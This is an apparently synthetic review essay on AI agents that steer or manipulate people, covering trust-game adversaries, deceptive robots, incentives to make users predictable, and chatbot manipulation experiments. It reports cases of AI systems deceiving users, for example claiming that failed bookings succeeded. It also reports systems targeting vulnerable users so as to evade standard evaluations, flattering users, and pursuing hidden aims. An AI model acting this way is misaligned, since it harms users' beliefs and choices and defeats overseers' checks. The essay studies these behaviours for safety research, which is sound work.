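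The second task tested impulse control. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which came up in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared, and it didn't see people's responses. It placed more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shape was equally likely on every trial. The effect is small, but the adversary couldn't adapt to each person.

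The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled amount to return. One version of the adversary played 209 people and tried to earn as much as it could. It returned a lot in the early rounds, sharply reduced its repayments later, and returned nothing in the last round, much like the borrower in the earlier example. It earned significantly more than a player that returned random shares.

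Another version played with 155 people and aimed to equalise the two players' total earnings. It also built trust early, but then returned amounts that brought the totals closer together. The final gap was significantly smaller than with random repayments. As with ShapeLLM, the designers' choice of reward determined whether the steering was exploitative.

### Misleading a partner who trusts the robot

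In the trust game, the adversary exploited people's expectation that it would keep repaying. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a different kind of trust, the assumption that a robot's actions honestly reflect its abilities and goals.

Suppose a robot and a person are setting a table. They have two trips, and on each trip only one of them can carry plates, at most two. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table. Whoever carries *n* plates on a trip also takes a penalty, which is 0.2*n*² points for the robot and 0.25*n*² for the person. If the person knows the robot's penalty, the robot carries all four plates and gets 2.4 points, while the person gets 4. But a robot whose penalty was above *n*²/3 would carry only one plate at a time. The robot can therefore bring a single plate on the first trip, and a trusting person will conclude that carrying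 is hard for it and bring two on the second. Only three plates reach the table, and the robot gets 2.8 points while the person gets 2.

A more suspicious person would realise that the robot might be holding back to get help. If that person also had good reason to think the robot's costs were low, the trick would fail and the robot would carry all four plates. But if the person had no idea what the robot's costs were, suspicion wouldn't protect them, because seeing the robot carry only one plate would still be evidence that its costs were high.

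Misleading someone doesn't always harm them. In a simulation where a robot and a simulated person moved a table together, the robot began by pulling it the wrong way. The person concluded that the robot put more weight on saving effort than they had thought, and took over. Both did better than when the robot pushed normally. But if the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, this tactic could leave the robot worse off than more conventional strategies.

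Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a pole on a simulated cart alongside a virtual robot, with five trials for each of two strategies. Under one strategy, the robot always helped to balance the pole. Under the other, it unbalanced the pole at the start of the task to get people more involved, which could be useful in physical rehabilitation, where too much help can make patients passive. People spent more of the time controlling the cart under the second strategy (*p* < 0.001), but the pole stayed up for less time (*p* < 0.05).

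People reported understanding the two robots about equally well (*p* = 0.38), but the second one misled them into thinking that its goal wasn't to keep the pole up. It is less clear whether this belief made them work harder, because the robot was also pushing the pole over. People had to do more to keep it up, whatever they thought the robot's goal was. A comparison with random pushes of the same strength would have helped separate the two explanations.

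### When people fight back

Exploitation has worked less well on people than on artificial learners. The shaper earned almost everything it could against the small language model, while a similar kind of opponent earned about half of what it could against the students in the 60-round experiment. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary also did better against its model of people (76% of choices) than against people themselves (70%). They suggest the gap may come from differences between the people they modelled and the people they tested.

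People retaliate only if they can see that someone is treating them unfairly. In the task with the two squares, people saw only whether each choice had earned a reward, so the adversary's decisions could look like luck. The extortionate programs also looked like cautious cooperators from one round to the next, but students could see their defections and responded to them, cooperating 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. Results from artificial learners may therefore carry over to people better when an agent can hide its influence in their surroundings than when they can see an opponent taking more than its share.

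People who extort other people meet the same resistance. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that players tried to get more than their partners, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts led to a breakdown of cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones, and earned more overall only with a €10 bonus for competitiveness. Their partners often gave up earnings by defecting, but this didn't make the extortionate players more cooperative. An agent whose reward depends on beating its partner might persist in the same way.

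Resistance is also less effective against a more powerful player. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compared 13 powerful players who extorted their partners with 16 who didn't. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, and the other powerful players averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners cooperated at least as often as the other partners but averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other partners.

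## Why might a reward-maximising agent make people predictable or compliant?

An extortionate program gains at its partner's expense. An agent built to help people may also change them for the worse, because people are easier to help when they do the same thing every time.

Suppose a workshop robot holds out a tool at the start of each job and earns a reward of 1 if the person reaches for that tool. Half the jobs need a screwdriver and half need a wrench, in an order the robot can't predict. If the person takes whatever the job needs, the robot guesses right half the time. The robot could instead spend three jobs rearranging the bench so that the screwdriver is always closest to hand. It earns nothing during those jobs, but the person gets into the habit of starting with the screwdriver and from then on reaches for it 95% of the time.

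| Jobs so far | Total if the robot leaves the person alone | Total if it creates the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.85 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.80 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 16.15 |

Creating the habit benefits the robot from the seventh job onward. The person used to pick the right tool every time, but now picks it only half the time because the choice no longer depends on the job. This doesn't lower the robot's reward. A robot that values only the current job would leave the bench alone, because rearranging it would reduce the robot's expected reward by 0.5 with no benefit on that job.

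### An agent rewarded for stability

*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that, unlike the workshop robot, is explicitly rewarded for making its partner predictable. Its method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), extends LILI, the method behind the air-hockey robot. Learning a good response to every strategy a partner might use can take a lot of practice. If the partner settles on one strategy, the agent needs to learn only one good response.

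SILI therefore maximises a weighted average of two rewards:

*R* = (1 − *β*) *R*_task − *β* *d*(*z*ʲ, *z*ʲ⁻¹)

Here *z*ʲ is the agent's estimate of the partner's strategy in interaction *j*, and *d* measures how much that estimate has changed since the previous interaction. In five of the seven test tasks, *d* was 1 if the estimate had changed and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues set *β* to 0.5. In a task where they varied *β*, the agent did best with values between about 0.4 and 0.8. With less weight on stability, it never learned to keep the partner's strategy steady, and with more, it neglected the task.

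All seven tasks were simulations with scripted partners. In one, a fast car had to pass a slower one. If the fast car moved into the left lane early enough, the slower car kept to the right the next time. Otherwise, the slower car tried to block the lane the fast car had last used to pass. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

In another task, a speaker told the agent which of three landmarks to go to, using a code the agent had to work out. The speaker reliably kept the same code only if the agent came close during the previous interaction. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 interactions. LILI discovered it after about 1,250, but lost task reward by taking it and soon stopped.

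Wang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" that could see the partner's strategy. In two of the tasks, it did about as well as SILI without keeping the partner stable. Stability was valuable there because it made up for information the agent lacked. Likewise, if the workshop robot could read the job sheet, it would guess right every time and earn 20 over 20 jobs, so it would gain nothing from the habit.

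#### Does stability help the partner too?

Wang and colleagues argue that predictable behaviour can help people coordinate. They give the example of two volleyball players who might both go for a ball that lands between them. If one visibly steps back, the other knows to take it. Conventions such as passing on the left work in the same way, and sharing a convention matters much more than which one people choose.

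This is convincing when all the stable strategies suit the partner equally well. But Wang and colleagues judge strategies by the *agent's* reward and report none for the partner. The screwdriver habit would pass their test, because the robot does at least as well when the person always takes the screwdriver as when they always take the wrench.

The two cases also differ in what becomes stable. The speaker's code stays fixed, but the messages still change with the goal, so the speaker loses nothing by being consistent. In the workshop, the person's choice itself stops changing. The agent would earn a stability bonus in both cases if its estimate of the strategy stayed the same.

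### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers who haven't asked for stability need another way to predict such an effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some nodes represent the agent's decision and its reward. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its expected reward would change if its decision affected that variable and nothing else. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

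In their example, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system has a control incentive on those opinions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, for instance, so the system could get more clicks by recommending posts that stir strong emotions. The user's initial opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts, so the system has no control incentive on them. In the workshop, the path runs from the layout of the bench, through the habit, to the correct guess.

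A system can have a control incentive on something it has no record of. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical data on both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The students' opinions therefore belong in the causal diagram even though the system stores only clicks, and withholding data about opinions doesn't remove the path through them.

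These diagrams don't show the size of an incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The workshop diagram would be the same if the habit made the person only 55% predictable. The robot would then earn 9.35 over 20 jobs by creating the habit, less than the 10 it gets by leaving the person alone.

### Having an incentive, acting on it and intending it

A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. They study systems that can improve their performance by changing their own inputs. For example, a recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or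 by making them more predictable.

Training the system on immediate reward only is one apparent way to hide this incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward, but having cooperated in the previous round adds 1, so always cooperating earns a higher average reward (0) than always defecting (−0.5). An agent trained only on the current reward should still defect, and agents did learn to defect under ordinary training.

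The result often changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. A learner's earlier cooperation tends to raise its reward when the learners are compared, so that learner gets copied. Similarly, a company that kept copying the settings of whichever workshop robots guessed best could spread the settings that lead robots to instil habits in people, even if it had trained every robot only on the current job.

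This can also happen without copying. A standard Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards and was not part of a population still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore attributed the benefit of its previous move to its current one.

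None of these agents planned to change anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reserve *intent* for systems whose behaviour is best understood as reasoning or planning about how an action will affect some objective. Tian and colleagues' teaching robot, by contrast, fits this description because it used a model of how a push would change the operator's beliefs to plan its actions, while a recommender whose settings came from repeated copying does not. One possible test is whether the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, if someone puts the workshop bench back as it was and the robot finds another way to keep the wrench out of reach, the robot appears to be planning.

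Whether a system steers people with or without a model of how they learn makes little difference to the person with the habit, but it matters more to whoever has to fix the system. Removing the model might stop a planner from steering, but it wouldn't help with a system that never had one. Carroll and colleagues also stress that designers are responsible in both cases.

### Evidence from trained systems

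#### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service in which showing readers an article raises their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, only one type of reader was usually left.

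The simulation was built so that readers would change under any recommender. The training method made them change more only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Some of the gain came from losing readers who were hard to predict, which made the audience more predictable without changing anyone's mind.

Kasirzadeh and Evans report a more direct case of steering. Their Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably. As in the workshop, the agent changes the person first and is rewarded later. Here too, the researchers had programmed the users so that the agent could change them.

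#### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, towards responses that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users.

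Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear that. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant began trying to talk users out of their trips, since a user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to complain about not getting one.

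In a version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick them out from cues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A model that can tell the two groups apart gains reward from the 2% without losing any from the rest, so even a very small group is worth targeting. This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model scored the same as before training.

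Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate them. This resembles intent, but Williams and colleagues don't conclude that the model intended harm, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

Most of this evidence shows agents exploiting people who are already compliant rather than making them compliant. The conversations lasted one or two turns, too short to form a habit. The booking assistant comes closer to making people compliant, as does a task in which the model pushed undecided users towards harmful choices, though Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, where lasting influence should bring more reward, and saw no significant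 increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better algorithm would learn.

#### Real users, 2025 and 2026

Later work has used real users instead of simulated ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji, which about 0.1% of replies ordinarily do. They then tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

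| Weight on the heart prediction | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A chatbot rewarded for heart reactions learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. It sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who hadn't finished. This confirms that a model will exploit a quirk in real feedback, but it doesn't show that users changed. It also counts against the idea that such systems inevitably learn to keep people hooked, since ending conversations early is a poor way to do that.

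OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a product update. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o began flattering users, validating their doubts and urging them to act on impulse. Its training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward, combined with other changes, probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete.

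Williams and colleagues had to assume that some real users would reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they do. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. In some, users repeatedly asked Claude to write messages to a romantic interest and seemed to send what it wrote. Severe cases of each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

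The ratings fell well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when people appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings can therefore penalise harm that people recognise, but will tend to reward harm they don't.

Developers often train assistants on a *preference model*, which scores replies, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. This is a reason for less concern, because the incentive in raw ratings didn't pass strongly into this preference model. The study is observational, and can't show whether Claude's training made anyone more dependent or whether people who were already dependent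 gave more thumbs-up.

### When predictability isn't worth creating

The workshop robot creates the habit only because doing so increases its total reward. The gain would be smaller if the robot gave less weight to future jobs. Suppose each job counts *γ* times as much as the one before. Over an endless series of jobs, creating the habit increases total reward only if 0.95*γ*³ is greater than 0.5, so *γ* has to be above about 0.81. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step.

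Short horizons also cause problems. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That change should make momentary flattery less rewarding, but it also gives an agent more time to benefit from changing what satisfies people. Krueger and colleagues' experiments also show that a system can act on long-term incentives even when its designers thought they had given it a short horizon.

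An agent also has no reason to steer people if its influence is too weak. People don't always stay influenced, as when drivers learned to get around Sagheb and colleagues' car. If the person in the workshop had a 30% chance of dropping the habit for good after each job, the robot would only break even over 20 jobs. This is less reassuring for a system with millions of users, because it can find the few whose habits last, as the model in the therapy task found its 2%.

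A better reward makes more of a difference. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 only when the person takes the tool it holds out and that tool is the one the job needs. Suppose it can also spend three unrewarded jobs teaching the person to point at the tool they need, after which it gets the tool right 95% of the time.

| Total over 20 jobs | Rewarded for guessing what the person takes | Rewarded only if the job needs it too |
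|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Create the screwdriver habit | 16.15 | 8.08 |
| Teach the person to point | 16.15 | 16.15 |

With the original reward, the robot has no reason to prefer a person who communicates to one who always grabs the screwdriver. It would choose to create the habit if doing so took two jobs instead of three. With the shared reward, the habit is worse than doing nothing, and an informed partner is worth twice as much as a compliant one. Even then, teaching yields a net gain only from the seventh job. In their work on transparency, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey similarly found that a robot that shared the person's reward sometimes did better in short tasks by leaving the person uninformed.

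The shared reward depends on knowing what each job needs. Without the job sheet, a robot would probably have to infer this from what the person does, much as Sadigh and colleagues inferred a driver's reward from how the driver drove. This works well while the person chooses freely, but once the habit has formed, the robot would infer that 95% of jobs need a screwdriver. It would then count the person's needs as met on nearly every job, so creating the habit would again seem the best plan.

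## Do people notice that they are being steered, and do they accept it?

Someone who works with the workshop robot could complain about the screwdriver habit, and the designers could then correct the robot's reward. But the person would first have to notice that they now pick the wrong tool more often, and attribute this to the way the robot rearranged the bench rather than to tiredness or a run of odd jobs. They would also have to object to what the robot did after hearing why it did it.

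Studies often run these steps together, so it helps to keep four measures apart:

- *Change*: does the person act or believe differently from how they would have without the agent's influence?
- *Awareness*: do they notice a change in themselves?
- *Attribution*: do they think the agent caused it?
- *Approval*: do they accept it once they know what the agent did and why?

Researchers can measure change by comparing people with a control group. They have to ask people about the other three, and a question can give someone the idea.

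Two earlier results show that the measures can diverge. People whom Tian and colleagues' robot taught to handle a biased arm improved without noticing it. Drivers who encountered Sagheb and colleagues' unpredictable car reported more pressure to change what they were doing, but that answer doesn't separate awareness from attribution. Neither result shows whether people approved of being steered.

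### A robot that reaches first

A robot may affect people's choices just by trying to help early. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, had 99 people sit across from a robot arm and choose among three bins of unfamiliar sweets, which they could keep. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and a simple model guessed which bin they liked most. In the final round, the arm moved towards that bin for a third of the participants, moved towards the bin they seemed to like least for another third, and stayed still for the rest. Then buttons lit up and people chose.

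When the arm moved towards the predicted favourite, 42% of people took it. When the arm stayed still, the model's prediction matched 33% of choices, no better than chance. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.61), and neither was the effect of moving towards the least-liked bin (*p* = 0.75). But with 33 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the arm raised the share from 33% to about 67%, so it can't rule out a moderate influence.

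Of the 66 people who saw the arm move, 58 mentioned the movement when the researchers asked how the last round had differed. The other eight reported no difference or only minor ones. These answers show that most people noticed what the robot did, but not whether they noticed any effect on themselves.

One participant commented that they felt the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and said this led them to pick a different one. Another briefly considered switching away from the sweets the arm had approached, but stayed with them partly to make the robot's job easier. Because comments were optional, they don't show how common either reaction was. People who resist a robot and people who go along with it shift the average in opposite directions, so a group result near zero can hide real effects on individuals.

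Newman and colleagues avoided asking people what they intended to choose, because asking beforehand might have changed the choice and asking between rounds might have made people watch their own decisions more closely. They also advertised the study as a "handover game" to draw attention away from the arm's early movements. These precautions make the measurement of change more reliable, but they make it harder to tell whether people noticed the arm's influence or attributed their choices to it.

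### Advice with a hidden aim

Chatbots have produced much clearer changes. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 adults to a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative ones, all built on GPT-4o. Participants imagined either buying products or dealing with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. In each of three scenarios, they rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

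Under their instructions, the two manipulative assistants would earn 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. One of them also had a list of psychological tactics. The first column of figures in the table counts scenarios, and the other two count people.

| Scenario and assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Found the assistant helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive |
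|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant on purchases, which would narrow the gap but leave it large. The first column also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another.

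Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The high helpfulness ratings support this, but the last column shows only the minimum number of people who were suspicious. The researchers took it from answers about overall impressions and never asked directly about motives, so someone could have been suspicious without writing it down.

For purchases, adding tactics roughly doubled the share of people who mentioned a motive but did not increase the share who moved to a harmful option. With about 40 people in each group, the difference in suspicion between the two manipulative assistants could be chance. If it is real, crude tactics mostly work against the manipulator, and training that penalised an assistant for users' complaints could teach it to steer people without using such tactics.

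#### Why one person can't easily tell

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person picked an everyday question they might ask a chatbot, then rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a conversation of five to ten turns with an assistant. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot or getting them to spend more. Others had a prosocial one, such as encouraging the user to seek support from other people. Assistants in the control group gave balanced advice.

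Conversations with harmful aims moved people's beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. Those with prosocial aims moved beliefs by roughly zero, and beliefs in the control group moved by 1.4 points. Tailoring the conversation to the user's personality and values made little difference. Shen and colleagues point out that many people may have already agreed with the prosocial position, leaving little room for their beliefs to move, so the result doesn't show that people resist influence when it is good for them.

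Individual shifts in belief varied far more than these averages. In the control group, the standard deviation of the shifts was 22 points, so many people changed their minds by 10 points or more even though the agent had no hidden aim. If the shifts followed a bell curve, a random person from the harmful-aim groups would have moved further in the agent's direction than a random person from the control group only about 61% of the time. Researchers can attribute the average difference to the agent because they assigned people to groups at random. A user has only one conversation and no control group, so even someone who knows that their opinion moved by 10 points can't tell from this whether anyone was steering them.

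Reading the transcript doesn't help much to detect influence either. Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from existing systems for detecting manipulation, persuasion or dishonesty to all the conversations. Only one, a rating of overall persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. Language models that predicted each person's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual shifts. Manipulative wording is evidently different from actual influence, so a user who watches for flattery or false urgency may miss what changes their beliefs.

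*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses paired scenarios, with and without a manipulative tactic, to study whether people recognise the tactic. It also examines whom people hold responsible. This design can show whether people recognise a tactic in a prepared example, but not whether they notice their own opinions changing.

### Warning people while it happens

If people can't detect steering unaided, an interface could point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested such an interface on 488 people in the US. Everyone talked to the same kind of agent, which had a harmful hidden aim adapted from the earlier study by Shen and colleagues. After the agent's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant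 words, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. This 78% reduction is strong evidence that this package of warnings weakens this agent's influence. People in both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their opinion, so growing confidence does not show that someone has escaped influence.

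The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The agent chose its tactic before writing each reply and passed the choice to the interface, so the labels didn't depend on a separate detector. When two of the researchers tried to label tactics and aims in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

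Smith and colleagues had also told the agent to push less when a user resisted. If the warnings led people to resist more, part of the 12-point difference may come from the agent pushing less. No one saw the same warnings on an honest assistant. That comparison would show whether people became better at judging advice or just distrusted any assistant with a warning.

The warned participants confronted the agent about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed the content of its advice in 28.4% and went along with the conversation without resisting in 40.5%. The last figure may overstate how passive they were, because roughly three of every eight messages came before the warning.

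Awareness also depends on how obvious the manipulation is. In interviews with 12 volunteers, an early version of the agent was often so blatant that they recognised the manipulation without the labels. The researchers made the agent subtler for the main experiment. One volunteer had felt pushed but couldn't say how until the labels named it. This suggests that an interface can help people identify what is influencing them even when they already sense that something is wrong.

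#### Telling people afterwards

At the end, Smith and colleagues told both groups about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. All ratings are out of 7.

| Rating of the advice | No warnings: before, after being told | Warnings: before, after being told |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91, 3.93 | 3.76, 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30, 5.28 | 5.55, 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74, 4.09 | 3.70, 3.29 |
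| I plan to act on it | 4.24, 3.63 | 3.23, 2.81 |

People who learned the truth only at the end became more critical, but they still rated the advice more favourably than the warned group had before the debriefing. A late explanation seems to affect ratings less than a timely one. The researchers didn't measure belief again after the debriefing, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation undid the 15-point shift, which matters for any plan to steer people first and explain later.

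Warnings also lowered people's trust in AI assistants in general. Agreement that such assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the warned group but hardly changed in the other group (4.60 to 4.54), although both groups had heard about the hidden aim by then. The drop in trust could help or harm people, depending on whether the assistants they go on to use deserve trust.

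#### When openness costs the agent little

Disclosure should weaken influence that depends on confusion, like the drone's, but not influence that works only if people understand it, like the bridge car's punishments.

Some teaching may also work when people are told about it. People in the reaching experiment adapted to the misleading cursor even though they knew about it. A robot that exaggerates an arm's bias might therefore tell the operator so at the start and still speed up the involuntary part of learning. It might lose some of the effect on deliberate learning, because an operator who knows the error is exaggerated could discount it. A simple, direct test would be to repeat Tian and colleagues' experiment and tell half the operators what the robot is doing.

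### Would people agree to it?

There is much less evidence on approval. After revealing the agent's aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but left the answers out of their published analysis. They also left out the answers to a question they asked before the debriefing, about what participants thought the agent was trying to achieve, which would have measured attribution directly.

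People's intention to act on the advice is a poor measure of whether they accept being steered. After the debriefing, people who had received no warnings still rated that intention at an average of 3.63 out of 7, but someone may find a suggestion useful and still object to how the agent delivered it. The question about moral wrongness is also inadequate because it concerns the agent's aim, and a person could endorse the aim while resenting the method.

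Shen and colleagues' study was well designed to test whether acceptance depends on the agent's goal, because participants also judged the hidden aim once they knew it, and some of the aims were prosocial. For robots, the comments that Newman and colleagues collected offer a hint. Several participants liked the robot arm when it went to the sweets they wanted, and several disliked it when it went elsewhere. But the arm was already doing what the satisfied participants wanted, so their comments don't show that people would accept a robot that changed their minds, even for a good reason.

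Smith and colleagues tested the effect of openness only for a harmful aim. Exposing that aim lowered ratings of the agent's ethics from 4.59 to 2.81 out of 7, a sensible reaction to learning that an adviser is working against you. This doesn't show that people punish openness itself. To test that, an experiment would need to give an agent a *helpful* aim and vary whether the agent announces it, which none of these experiments did.

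People can approve only of outcomes they can see. They will therefore overlook some harms, such as the false beliefs that users in Sharma and colleagues' study didn't mark down, and undervalue some help, such as the teaching that operators in Tian and colleagues' study didn't know had worked.

The samples limit what these studies can show. The robot studies used small groups, often recruited around a university, and most sessions lasted minutes. The chatbot experiments had hundreds of participants, but these were mainly paid online volunteers who talked to an agent once, in scenarios chosen to avoid serious harm. None of the three experiments followed up to see whether the changes lasted or whether participants later minded them.

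The studies discussed here of robots that teach or nudge report ratings of comfort, trust, predictability and performance. The closest they come to measuring approval is Mun and colleagues' finding that drivers felt less comfortable with a car built to influence them. A driver can accept the car's purpose despite feeling uncomfortable, or feel comfortable only because they don't know what that purpose is. To measure informed approval, researchers would have to tell people what the robot tried to change, how, and with what result, then ask whether they would agree to it again.

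## Which preferences should count when an agent changes what a person wants?

Asking people whether they would agree to be steered again works poorly when the steering has changed what they want, because it is the changed person who answers. Tian and colleagues simulated two cases of this kind. In one, the robot led an operator to prefer a safer route to a cup. In the other, an operator wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has enough room. The robot's sensors have detected which one, and its reward is

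*r* = −(*x* − *θ*\*)ᵀ*Q*(*x* − *θ*\*) − *u*ᵀ*Ru* − ‖*u* − *u*_H‖²

Here *x* is the arm's position and *θ*\* is the tray with room. The first term penalises distance from that tray, and the second penalises effort. The third is the teaching reward's penalty for overriding the operator. As in the cup task, the formula does not reward persuasion, but the robot saved effort later by changing the operator's mind early. Tian and colleagues assumed that "the robot knows best", so they judged the results by the robot's standard.

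The simulated operator never learns that a tray is full. They treat the arm's movement, half of which comes from the robot, as evidence of which tray they want. Suppose there are two trays, the operator starts out 90% committed to the full one, and each push from the robot produces a movement that is three times as likely from someone heading for the other tray as from someone heading for the full one. The operator's commitment to the full tray falls to 75%, then 50%, then 25%. The pushes would change the operator's preference just as much if the robot's sensors were wrong and the tray had space, although a real operator might look in the tray and see this.

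If the operator's deeper aim is for the object to end up somewhere it fits, only a subgoal has changed, and an operator who knew the facts would approve of the new tray both before and after the change. Tian and colleagues expect that robots will often fail to represent the difference between a subgoal and a deeper aim. A change is harder to judge when the person has no deeper aim to judge it by.

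In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could follow her earlier preferences, her later ones, whatever she wants at each moment, or what she would have wanted if she had never used it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form some preferences through the interaction itself, so the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to follow. In that case, there may be no earlier preference to go back to.

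### One history, several scores

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward MDP*. Like Tian and colleagues' planner, it has a transition function that covers both the person and the world, *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*). But it has a separate reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), for each cognitive state *θ* the person could be in. Each of these functions can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state.

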